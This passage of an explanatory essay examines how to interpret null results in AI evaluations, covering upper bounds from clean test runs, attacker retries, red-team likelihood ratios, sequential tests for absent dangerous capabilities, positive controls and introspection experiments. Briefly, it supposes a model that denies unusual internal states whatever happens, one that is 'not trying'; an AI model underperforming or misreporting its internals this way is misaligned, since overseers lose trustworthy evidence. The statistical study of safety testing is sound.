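| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% | 98% |

Seven of the eight sets are large enough to exclude a rate of 1%, but none is large enough to exclude 0.1%. A developer whose model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts can claim a rate below about 1 in 174 on prompts of that kind. Kaur recommends publishing this figure instead of reporting only that no harmful answers appeared.

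The bound applies to the average rate over the mix of cases in the test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues study software that estimates customers' ages, so that shops can refuse to sell restricted goods to children. One of their examples uses 60 children, ten of each age from 12 to 17. If the software mistook none of them for an adult, the average error rate would be at most 4.9%. But a 17-year-old is much easier to mistake for an adult than a 12-year-old, and the test includes only ten 17-year-olds, so the error rate for that age could be as high as 26%.

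### Low rates and repeated attempts

A system that succeeds in 1% of attempts looks incapable in a short test. But if someone can make 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. At 0.1% per attempt, it takes 1,000 attempts to reach the same chance.

An attacker who makes as many attempts as the tester did may succeed even though the tester never did. After 100 trials with no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 2.95%. At that rate, 100 attempts would all fail only 5% of the time, so another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To show that an attacker making 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of any success, the tester has to rule out a success rate of about 0.05%, which takes roughly 5,800 trials with no successes. In general, meeting this standard takes about 58 times as many trials as the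 attacker will make attempts.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. A programmer can run malware to see whether it works, but a novice with 100 different laboratory protocols, one of them correct, may have no practical way to find out which. The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but repeated attempts will not help with a problem that the model never solves.

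Safety tests often cover many prompts but try each one only a few times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a test with three samples per prompt, in which several models had no failures on a large majority of prompts. For any single prompt, three samples without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

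Reducing the randomness of a model's answers does not ensure that a few test runs will reveal its failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of repeated runs at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model choose the most probable token every time. A prompt that failed at that rate would pass three runs in a row 84% of the time.

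### The FrontierMath Erdős problems

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, introduces a test in which most of the scores were zero. The test consists of 68 open conjectures, all posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It has a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time for each attempt.

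GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none of the 68 problems. For each, the upper bound on the average success rate with comparable problems is about 4.3%. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 2.9%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 10.2%.

On these scores alone, Astra's lead over any one of the other models could easily be luck. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, both solutions would come from Astra about a quarter of the time. But *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) also reports further attempts by Astra. Counting the original run, it solved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, never spending more than $300. The other models had failed at both, though with only one attempt each. Astra's repeated successes are better evidence that its lead is real than its score of two.

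"Comparable problems" is hard to define because the 68 are not a random sample. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős problems, picked them from 652 open ones because they seemed especially difficult and interesting. The 4.3% bound therefore does not apply to the other open problems, many of which are probably easier.

Bloom also chose only problems that were still open in August 2026. He estimates that AI had already solved three to five problems of similar calibre by then. A list drawn up a year earlier might have included some of them, and the older models might then have scored more than zero.

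The conjectures also overlap. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and Bloom acknowledges that one new insight might solve all seven. Another three propose different answers (5, 6 and 7) to the same question, so a proof of one would disprove the other two.

A reader who cares only about these 68 conjectures does not need a random sample. The four models solved none of them, but it is uncertain whether they would in another attempt or with more money. Astra's results suggest that extra attempts or money can matter. Across all its attempts, some with larger budgets, it solved five conjectures at least once. It solved one of these in two of four attempts and two others in one of three. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

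Epoch AI also made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, and none succeeded. The rule of three, which would give a bound of 1.7%, doesn't apply here because every conjecture that Astra solved had been removed, so the 56 left could not include any successes. Astra may still be able to solve some of them, since a conjecture that it solves in one attempt out of three has a 30% chance of remaining unsolved after three attempts.

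The need for a formal proof may also explain a low score. An OpenAI model's proof settling another Erdős problem was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The 4.3% bounds how often a model produces a checked Lean proof within the budget, but the model may find correct arguments more often than that.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. These solutions do not contradict the bound, which applies to four particular models working under fixed conditions. But a statement about "AI" in general based on those four zeros would soon have become false.

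### Trials that are not independent

Suppose a tester gives a model 50 prompts, samples ten answers to each, and finds no harmful ones. The rule of three for 500 trials gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of harmful answers. But answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so these trials are not independent.

Statisticians measure this likeness with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the answers are independent and 1 if the answers to each prompt are either all harmful or all harmless. With m answers per prompt, the usual correction divides the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 500 answers are equivalent to about 91 independent trials.

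Kaur warns that putting this smaller number into the formula for the bound is only a rough method, because the design effect describes the variance of an average rather than the chance of a clean run. The alternative is a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own rate of harmful answers and the rates vary according to a beta distribution. For this example, the two methods give noticeably different bounds:

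| Treatment of the 500 clean answers | Upper bound on the average rate |
|---|---|
| 500 independent trials | 0.6% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 91 independent trials, ρ = 0.5 | 3.2% |
| 50 trials, one for each prompt | 5.8% |

A run with no harmful answers cannot be used to estimate ρ, because there is no clustering to measure. The tester has to take ρ from other models or earlier tests, or count each prompt as one trial. Counting each prompt as one trial is safe for any ρ, as long as the prompts are independent of each other.

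The prompts in a benchmark may not be independent, because benchmarks often contain many versions of the same request. If the 520 prompts of AdvBench came in families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

Kaur finds a similar difficulty in Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. Four of 328 prompts produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. However, the model answered each prompt five times, and for one of the four prompts, only about half of the answers were harmful in this way. The report gives the number of prompts with a bad answer but not the number of bad answers, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer, which is what a user would experience.

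Attempts by the same human tester can be extremely dependent. An expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the model's last reply, has completed one trial in Kaur's terms. An independent second trial would need a different expert who knows nothing of the first attempt. Five failed campaigns of this kind are consistent with a success rate of up to 45%, but that rate is for an expert's whole campaign and can't be compared directly with a rate per prompt.

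### Using the bound in further calculations

An upper bound is deliberately cautious, and combining several bounds can make the result too cautious. Suppose a developer tests ten kinds of harmful request, with 300 trials each, and sees no successes. The upper bound for each kind is about 1%, so the average of the ten bounds is also about 1%. But the 3,000 trials taken together limit the average rate to about 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper on the rule of three, warns that combining probabilities this way compounds the pessimism beyond the intended 5%.

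*The First Positive* gives the medical example of a test with no false positives in 13,000 opportunities. The upper bound on its false-positive rate is 3 in 13,000. For a very rare disease, a positive result would be correct only 1.7% of the time at that rate, and 100% of the time if the rate were zero. A doctor who always used the upper bound would dismiss almost every positive result, which is not cautious if the disease is dangerous.

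*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using what is already known about similar cases to calculate a probability for every possible success rate. This is more useful for decisions than an upper bound, but people who disagree about the starting assumptions will get different answers. The upper bound doesn't require such assumptions, so it is easier to use in a dispute.

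### Testing for absence directly

Developers can also use a test that requires them to show that a capability is absent. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, listed for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) starts from the null hypothesis that the success rate is at or above a safety threshold. The tester may declare the capability absent, meaning that its success rate is below the threshold, only if the data reject that hypothesis. As in a non-inferiority test, a developer who runs too few trials therefore can't claim absence.

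If there are no successes, this gives the same answer as the upper bound. The test can also allow for a few successes, in which case the p-value is the probability of seeing so few if the rate were exactly at the threshold. For a threshold of 1%:

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

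A test that allows no successes will fail about a quarter of models whose success rate is one-tenth of the threshold. A developer who expects an occasional success should plan a larger test that allows for it.

Testers have to set the plan before testing starts, because a tester who restarts the count after every success will eventually get 299 trials in a row without one from almost any model. If the true success rate is 1%, this takes about 1,900 trials on average.

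A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every trial without this problem. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how probable the results so far would be under two success rates. Suppose the rates are 1% and 0.1%, and the tester stops when the results are 20 times as probable under one as under the other. Each failure slightly favours 0.1%, and each success strongly favours 1%.

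With no successes, this test ends after 332 trials with the conclusion that the rate is below 1%. One success extends it to 587 trials, while two successes in the first 179 end it with the opposite conclusion. The fixed test that allows one success always needs 473 trials, so the sequential version needs about 30% fewer when the capability is absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average reductions of up to 40% in such cases.

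They also correct for testing several capabilities at once. With ten capabilities, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of clean trials needed to exclude a 1% rate from 299 to 528. A false positive here means calling a capability absent when it is present, so the correction makes it harder to declare a model safe. In OpenAI's study of biological threats, the same kind of correction made a possible danger harder to detect. A developer who makes a claim only if all ten capabilities pass does not need the correction, since any capability above its threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing.

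Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were underpowered. For example, a test of 100 trials cannot show that a model's success rate is below a 1% threshold, because even zero successes would be consistent with a rate of up to 3%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi used the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. A developer could reply that it had meant a higher threshold, but it would then have to state what rate of dangerous success it would accept.

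## How far a null result should change belief

An upper bound on a system's success rate does not give the probability that the system has the capability. The popular saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" implies that a null result should not change this probability at all.

### Why the saying is wrong

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" cannot be literally true. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, explains why with Sober's example of an expedition looking for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. The expedition is more likely to find such a fossil if the species have a common ancestor than if they don't, so it is less likely to find nothing if they have one. Finding nothing is therefore evidence against common ancestry, though it may be very weak evidence.

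The same reasoning applies to a test of an AI system, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. The odds of a capability are the probability that the system has it divided by the probability that it doesn't. A result multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is with the capability divided by how probable it is without. For a null result:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (1 − power) / (1 − significance level)

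A null result makes the capability less probable whenever the test's power is higher than its significance level, because the ratio is then below 1. The test only has to be more likely to come out positive if the capability exists than if it doesn't.

| Power (5% significance level) | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a null result, if 10% before | If 50% before | If 90% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
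| 5% | 1.00 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 36% | 0.67 | 7% | 40% | 86% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 2% | 17% | 65% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1% | 10% | 49% |

The Active Site trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. If someone had considered a doubling and no effect equally likely, learning only that the result was not significant should have lowered their probability of a doubling from 50% to 40%.

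Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, explains that the probability before a test is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result. With 90% power and even odds, the system has a 47.5% chance of passing, which would raise the probability that it has the capability to about 95%, and a 52.5% chance of failing, which would lower it to about 10%. The weighted average is the original 50%. So a developer who would have advertised a pass as evidence of a capability cannot consistently treat a failure as no evidence.

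### Using the actual score

Because the formula is based on power, it ignores how far a failing score falls below the bar. In the photograph test with 20 pairs, all the failing scores taken together have a likelihood ratio of 0.60 for a system that is right 70% of the time against a guesser, so even odds fall to 37%. The individual scores differ widely:

| Correct answers out of 20 | Likelihood ratio, 70% against 50% | Probability of the 70% rate, starting from even odds |
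|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5.2 | 84% |
| 12 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 15% |
| 8 | 0.03 | 3% |

A system that gets 14 right has failed the test, but that score is about five times as likely at a true rate of 70% as under guessing. Sober's argument shows that the bare report "not significant" should lower belief in the capability, but not that every non-significant score should. In the Active Site trial, the counts are stronger evidence against a doubling than the bare report is. The chatbot group had four completions and the other group had five, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.4 for a doubling. That would lower a 50% belief in a doubling to about 30%, although this calculation ignores the tasks in which the chatbot group did better.

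### Agreeing on the direction but not the size

Strevens accepts Sober's argument but thinks the saying can be read more charitably. Everyone agrees that an expedition won't find the fossil of an animal that never existed. It is much harder to agree on the probability of finding no fossil of an animal that did exist. That probability depends on where the animal lived, what ate it, how often such bodies became fossils and whether any of those fossils lay where the expedition dug. Two scientists who disagree about these matters will agree that the failed search counts against the animal's existence, but one may think it counts heavily and the other hardly at all.

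Strevens therefore suggests that the saying means absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. Evidence is objective to the extent that people can agree on the likelihood ratio. Finding the fossil is objective evidence that the animal existed, because the find would be impossible otherwise, whatever one thinks about fossilisation. He acknowledges that on this view no amount of fruitless searching would count as scientific evidence against the animal's existence, unless the search covered everywhere, and that this may go "a little too far".

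The power of an AI test can be uncertain, because a calculated power of 90% assumes that the test works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it has a fault which makes every system fail, such as a scoring program that rejects correct answers. A capable system then fails 28% of the time instead of 10%, and a null result lowers a 50% belief in the capability to 23%. Even unlimited questions would lower the likelihood ratio only to about 0.2, because the chance of a fault would remain.

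Evaluators can measure how often a test detects a capability by running it on a model known to have that capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. If they reported it, sceptics and developers would have less to disagree about.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that geologists who study the distant past rely on missing evidence even when they had little chance of finding any. Brewer thinks they are right to do so because it gives them a framework for investigating their auxiliary hypotheses. This doesn't contradict Sober, whose argument requires only that the evidence be more probable under one hypothesis than the other. But if the evidence was improbable under both, its absence should change belief very little, and finding out why the search failed may be more useful than adjusting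 the odds.

### Clean results from red teams

Red teams try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, calculated how much it should change belief when they find none. Her July 2026 preprint compares two hypotheses about the rate of harmful answers, one of them half the other, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that she says safety reports most commonly claim. Each prompt without a harmful answer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by (1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate). For 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set, the likelihood ratios are:

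| Rates compared | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.073 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.133% and 0.067% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In the first row, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. In the fourth row, it lowers that probability only to about 44%. At such low rates, both the safer and the more dangerous model would usually give no harmful answers to 520 prompts, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them.

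Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a given budget. If the budget allows at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for harms that rare. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, an older paper, makes a similar point about conventional software, where the reliability required in critical roles is often near or beyond the limits of current methods.

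How strong the evidence has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, so the regulator should require a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts to distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.5%, but 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

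The third row of the table shows what Kaur calls the crossing point. At these rates, a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.71 and a single harmful answer multiplies them by 1.41, so the two are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. At lower rates, one harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean result, because harmful answers are rare under both hypotheses but twice as likely under one. At higher rates, the clean result is stronger. The crossing point is inversely proportional to the number of prompts and is about 0.0007% for 100,000 prompts.

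Kaur presents this as a correction to critics who think safety benchmarks are almost worthless, noting that at a rate of 1% a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is easy to misread because at 1% a single harmful answer is also evidence for the safer model, with a ratio of 0.15. The more dangerous model would average 5.2 harmful answers in 520 prompts and the safer one 2.6, so one is below the average for both. A single harmful answer favors the safer model at all rates above twice the crossing point, or about 0.27% for 520 prompts.

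### Success rate and discrimination

A red team may also consist of experts who adapt each prompt to the model's last reply. The likelihood ratio of a failed campaign has the same form as before. The campaign's chance of success against a dangerous model replaces power, and its chance of success against an acceptable model replaces the significance level.

Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11, for the model being dangerous rather than acceptable. If dangerous models gave harmful answers to 0.1% of a fixed set of prompts and acceptable models to 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to provide equally strong evidence. Now suppose a second campaign also succeeds against 90% of dangerous models, but against 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because its scoring counts mild answers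 as harmful. One failure of this campaign has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.15, or 0.67, so even five independent failures are slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign.

These success rates are invented, but they show why the attack success rate that red teams usually publish is not enough to interpret a failure. A team that can break any model has a high success rate, but its occasional failures are no evidence of safety. Interpreting a failure also requires the success rate against acceptable models, which is harder to measure because someone first has to establish that the models are acceptable.

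### Capable against incapable

Kaur also compares a model that can produce a harmful output under some method of elicitation with one that cannot produce it at all. She writes that a null result here has a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever *n* is", where *n* is the number of trials. Her table of clean runs contradicts this. A capable model that produces the output in 0.1% of trials has a 59% chance of a clean run with 520 prompts but only a 0.7% chance with 5,000. An incapable model always has a clean run, so these figures are also the likelihood ratios, and 5,000 clean prompts reduce a 50% probability that the model is capable to less than 1%. The ratio stays close to 1 only while the number of trials times the success rate is small. When that product is 0.1, for example, the ratio is about 0.9.

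Her claim is more plausible if "capable" means only that some method would work, since the success rate in this particular test could then be extremely low. The likelihood ratio depends on which rates a capable model might have and how probable each one is. One person might consider every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Averaged over these rates, the chance of no successes in 520 prompts is 1 in 521, so a 50% belief that the model is capable falls to 0.2%. Another person might divide the rates from one in a million to 100% into tenfold ranges and consider each range equally likely. The average chance is then 51%, and a 50% belief falls only to 34%, or to about 25% after 5,000 prompts without a success.

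Both people reasoned correctly from the same result. The second expects low success rates to be common, and a few thousand prompts cannot rule them out.

### Bayes factors

A likelihood ratio averaged in this way is a Bayes factor. The prior distribution is the set of probabilities assigned to the possible effects before seeing the data. Researchers who study null results often put the null hypothesis on top of the fraction, so a factor above 1 favours the null. By convention, a factor of 3 counts as "substantial" evidence and a factor of 10 as "strong".

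Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, give a formula for a measured difference *d* with standard error *σ*. If the prior for a real effect is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation *s*, then:

Bayes factor for no effect = √(1 + s²/σ²) × exp(−½ × [d²/σ² − d²/(σ² + s²)])

In a trial with 25 people using an AI system and 25 without it, the standard error of the difference in mean scores is 0.28 standard deviations if scores are equally spread in both groups.

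| Standard deviation of the prior | Bayes factor for no effect, if the measured difference is 0 | If it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 4.1 |

The evidence for no effect grows as the prior widens, because a wide prior puts more probability on very large effects, and a result near zero counts heavily against those. With a prior standard deviation of 2, this small trial would provide "substantial" evidence of no effect even if the AI users did 0.3 standard deviations better. A reader worried only about moderate effects would use a narrower prior and find the trial uninformative. The prior therefore matters as much as the margin in an equivalence test. Researchers should choose the prior as early as they would choose a margin, and report how the conclusion changes with other priors.

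The two methods can also lead to different conclusions. A Bayes factor of this kind compares an effect of exactly zero with the alternatives, so in a very large study it can give strong evidence for a real effect even when an equivalence test shows that the effect is negligible.

### Replications of null results

Pawel and colleagues applied both methods to the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated published experiments. The project included 15 effects that the original researchers had treated as null results. Under one of the project's criteria, a replication was successful if neither the original result nor the repeat was significant, and 11 of the 15 met that criterion.

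Small samples meet this criterion more easily, so Pawel and colleagues instead asked whether both studies in each pair showed that any effect was smaller than 0.74 standard deviations, a generous margin. Only four pairs passed, and only one passed when they required a Bayes factor above 3 in both studies. To reach 11 successes, they would have needed a margin of more than two standard deviations in the first test or a prior with a standard deviation of almost 20 in the second.

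The original criterion missed a difference between two of the 11 pairs, both of which the project counted as successful replications. In one pair, both studies were reasonably large and measured small effects, with Bayes factors of 5 and 4.1 for no effect. In the other, both studies were tiny and measured large effects, and their Bayes factors slightly favoured a real effect.

The results were different for four pairs of null results from psychology and experimental philosophy. The Bayes factors supported the absence of an effect in three pairs, and the equivalence test supported a negligible effect only in the fourth. Pawel and colleagues suggest that the Bayes factors were higher here because the samples were larger and the effects smaller. The prior probably contributed too. Its standard deviation of 2 on a transformed scale of correlations implies that about a third of real effects would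 be correlations stronger than 0.96, which few psychologists would expect. A standard deviation of 0.5 would have made the Bayes factors up to four times smaller.

Repeated null results from low-powered tests can still be strong evidence against a claim. The likelihood ratios of independent tests multiply, so two null results from tests with 36% power lower a 50% probability to 31%, and six lower it to about 9%, slightly further than one null result from a test with 90% power would. But repetition does not help if all six tests have the same fault.

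### The next model

A null result is evidence about the model the evaluators tested, and developers often replace models within months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on Epoch AI's Erdős problems, but GPT-6 Astra scored above zero. Kaur's template for reporting red-team results therefore has a separate entry for each model.

Engineers face a similar question when they replace safety-critical software. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proposes a cautious Bayesian method that uses the old system's failure history as evidence about a new one believed to be better. If the new system is at least as reliable, a good record for the old one supports confidence in the new one. For dangerous capabilities, improvement has the opposite effect, because a better model is more likely to be able to help with a weapon. The old model's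 failure to help is therefore weaker evidence that its successor would also fail.

Low rates of harmful behaviour may also fail to carry over if they were due to incompetence. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested AI agents that operate smartphones, and separated safe actions from cases in which an agent did nothing useful at the decisive moment. More capable agents failed in this way much less often (the correlation with general performance was 0.91). When the researchers withheld screenshots in 200 cases, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% on average, while such failures rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Excluding these failures, the unsafe share was about 20% with screenshots and 18% without, so the agents had not become much more careful.

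Gemini, Claude and Seed models did nothing useful in 37–44% of cases and acted safely in 82–89% of the rest. A model that does nothing useful in 40% of cases and acts safely in 85% of the rest is unsafe in 9% of all cases. A successor that always manages to act, with the same 85% safety rate, would be unsafe in 15% of all cases.

An old null result can still serve as a starting point for estimating whether newer versions have a capability. Suppose a test with 90% power has reduced the probability of a dangerous capability from 50% to 10%, and the developer thinks each new version has a 20% chance of acquiring the capability if the previous one lacked it. Assuming that no version loses the capability, the probability is 28% for the next version, 42% for the second and 54% for the third, which is higher than before the test. If the developer repeats the test on the next version and again finds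 nothing, the probability for that version falls from 28% to about 4%.

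## When the fault lies in the test

Suppose a bug in the photograph test sends the system two blank images every time, so it can only guess. After 10,000 pairs it will score about 50%, with a 95% interval reaching only one percentage point to either side. This result would pass an equivalence test with a narrow margin, and it would give high severity to the claim that the system is hardly better than chance. Both calculations account for luck in the score but don't detect a fault that affects every question in the same way, so a larger sample only makes the misleading score more precise.

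### Assay sensitivity and positive controls

The test with blank images lacks what drug regulators call assay sensitivity. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an international guideline, defines this as a trial's "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". If a drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial could not have shown that it does. The second explanation is common. Drugs for depression and anxiety that have beaten placebos in many trials often fail to do so in other well-run ones. A trial can miss a real effect because patients skip their pills, recover without help or turn out not to have the disease.

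The guideline recommends a trial with three groups, one receiving the new drug, one a placebo and one a drug already known to work. The known drug is a positive control, a case in which the effect is known to be present. If it beats the placebo and the new drug doesn't, the result counts against the new drug. If neither beats the placebo, the trial provides little evidence about the new drug.

For an AI system, the positive control can be a model known to have the capability, given the same questions and scored the same way. Pfungst's alternating trials served as the positive control for Clever Hans. The Active Site trial compared only two groups. A third group of novices working beside an experienced biologist would have shown whether good help could raise the completion rate in the time available.

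A company trying to show that its drug is better than a placebo will fail if the trial lacks assay sensitivity, so it has a strong reason to run the trial well. But in a non-inferiority trial, patients who skip their pills make the two drugs look alike, so an ineffective drug may pass. FDA warns that the incentive to prevent such errors may be much weaker in these trials, although errors that add random variation still hurt the company by widening the confidence interval. Similarly, an AI developer that hopes to find no harmful answers has little to gain from discovering that its scoring program overlooks them.

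The guideline applies the same reasoning to side effects. A trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a certain harm should usually include a drug that does cause it, unless similar trials have reliably detected that harm before. A red team can do the equivalent by running its prompts and scoring on a model known to give harmful answers.

A positive control shows only that the test detects cases like the control. For example, a very strong drug may beat a placebo in a trial that is too crude to detect a weaker but useful drug.

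### Lindsey's claim about introspection

Language models readily answer questions about what is going on inside them, but they may be making the answers up. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released by Anthropic in 2025, Lindsey (2026) checked such answers by changing a model's internal state and then asking about it. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations that followed a request to talk about a certain word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey used the difference to represent the concept, and added it to the model's activations while asking whether the model detected an injected thought.

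At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

The 20% would mean little without sham trials, in which nothing was injected. Anthropic's production models made no false reports in 100 of these. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the base version of Gemma3-27B, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. That model, by contrast, reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one.

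Injecting a concept might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts during unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

### Ferrara's null result

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026 preprint) reports a much larger test with a null result. The test covered eight models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. All are open-weight, so their parameters are published and outsiders can alter their activations. Ferrara altered some activations while a model processed an ordinary benchmark question, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. Each altered trial was paired with a sham trial that had the same question and no alteration. The models were blind in that nothing in the text indicated which kind of trial it was.

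The main result is an AUROC of 0.5007. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but it has a simpler meaning. If one picks an altered trial and a sham trial at random, it is the probability that the model's report points more strongly to a change in the altered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reports give 1. For yes-or-no answers:

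AUROC = 0.5 + (share of "yes" in altered trials − share of "yes" in sham trials) / 2

A model that noticed 20% of the changes and never made a false report would score 0.60. A score of 0.5007 means the share of "yes" answers was 0.14 percentage points higher in altered trials, or about 16 extra "yes" answers over 11,216 pairs. Ferrara's equivalence test put the models' advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC.

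To show that the test could detect an ability, Ferrara trained a copy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, to report alterations. After training on 400 alterations, the copy reported all 100 new ones and made no false reports in 100 sham trials. By the rule of three, its true error rate in each kind of trial is below about 3%. The scoring program could therefore recognise correct reports, and a model could report this class of alteration.

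Ferrara also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, to tell altered trials from sham ones. It was right in 95.8% of new cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% for Mistral-7B, where guessing would give 50%. The probe was also retrained 200 times with shuffled labels and never did as well. In deeper layers, including Mistral-7B's final layer, the probe made no errors on 48 new cases. So the information was present in these two models, although it did not appear in their answers.

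These checks make the null result much more informative than the score alone, but the trained copy is a very strong positive control. It reported almost perfectly, so its success doesn't show how often the test would detect a weak ability. It had also learned to report one kind of change, in which a random vector replaced the activations for the first three tokens, whereas other parts of the study set activations to zero or weakened individual components of the model.

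Phi-4, one of the eight models, had 88 usable pairs, enough to detect an ability as strong as the one Lindsey reported. If it had noticed 20% of the changes without false reports, it would have given about 18 extra "yes" answers, which would have been hard to miss. Two other models had only 10 and 12 usable pairs because most of their replies were unreadable. With the same ability, they would have had an 11% and a 7% chance, respectively, of noticing nothing.

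### Why the bound is so narrow

Only two models contributed to the 0.15-point bound that the abstract presents alongside the eight models. Qwen2.5-7B supplied 7,570 of the 11,216 pairs and Mistral-7B the other 3,646. The comparison of all eight models has 508 usable pairs, between 10 and 94 per model, so it provides much less evidence about each one.

The two models' answers also hardly varied. A model that always gives the same answer, like a program that only prints "no", scores exactly 0.5. Since its answers never differ between altered and sham trials, the calculated standard error is zero, and an equivalence test succeeds at any margin, whether it uses ten pairs or ten thousand.

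Three of the eight models scored exactly 0.500 in the smaller comparison. In every usable trial, Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, also gave a constant answer in its ten usable pairs. The third, GLM-4-9B, varied its answers, reporting a change in 6 of 90 altered trials and 4 of 88 sham trials.

In the larger comparison, the published statistics imply that Qwen2.5-7B reported a change in only 2–3% of trials and Mistral-7B in about 95%. They also imply that only about two dozen of the 11,216 pairs had differing answers, if the pairs are treated as independent. At the 5% level, Ferrara's data support a margin of 0.11 points. If the models had answered at random and scored exactly 0.5, the same number of pairs would have supported a wider margin of about 0.55 points.

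The narrow bound is a fair description for someone who wants to monitor a model by asking it yes-or-no questions, since they would learn nothing from a model that always answers "no". It is weaker evidence about ability, because a model that has learned to deny having unusual internal states may answer "no" whatever happens. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, it may not be trying.

The bound also accounts only for chance variation. Ferrara dropped pairs that contained unreadable replies. Counting those replies as "no change" instead moves the AUROC to roughly 0.48, because alterations made replies unreadable more often. That shift of about two percentage points is more than ten times the bound. Neither method suggests that the models can detect changes, but the bound of 0.15 points understates the total uncertainty.

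### What the null result leaves open

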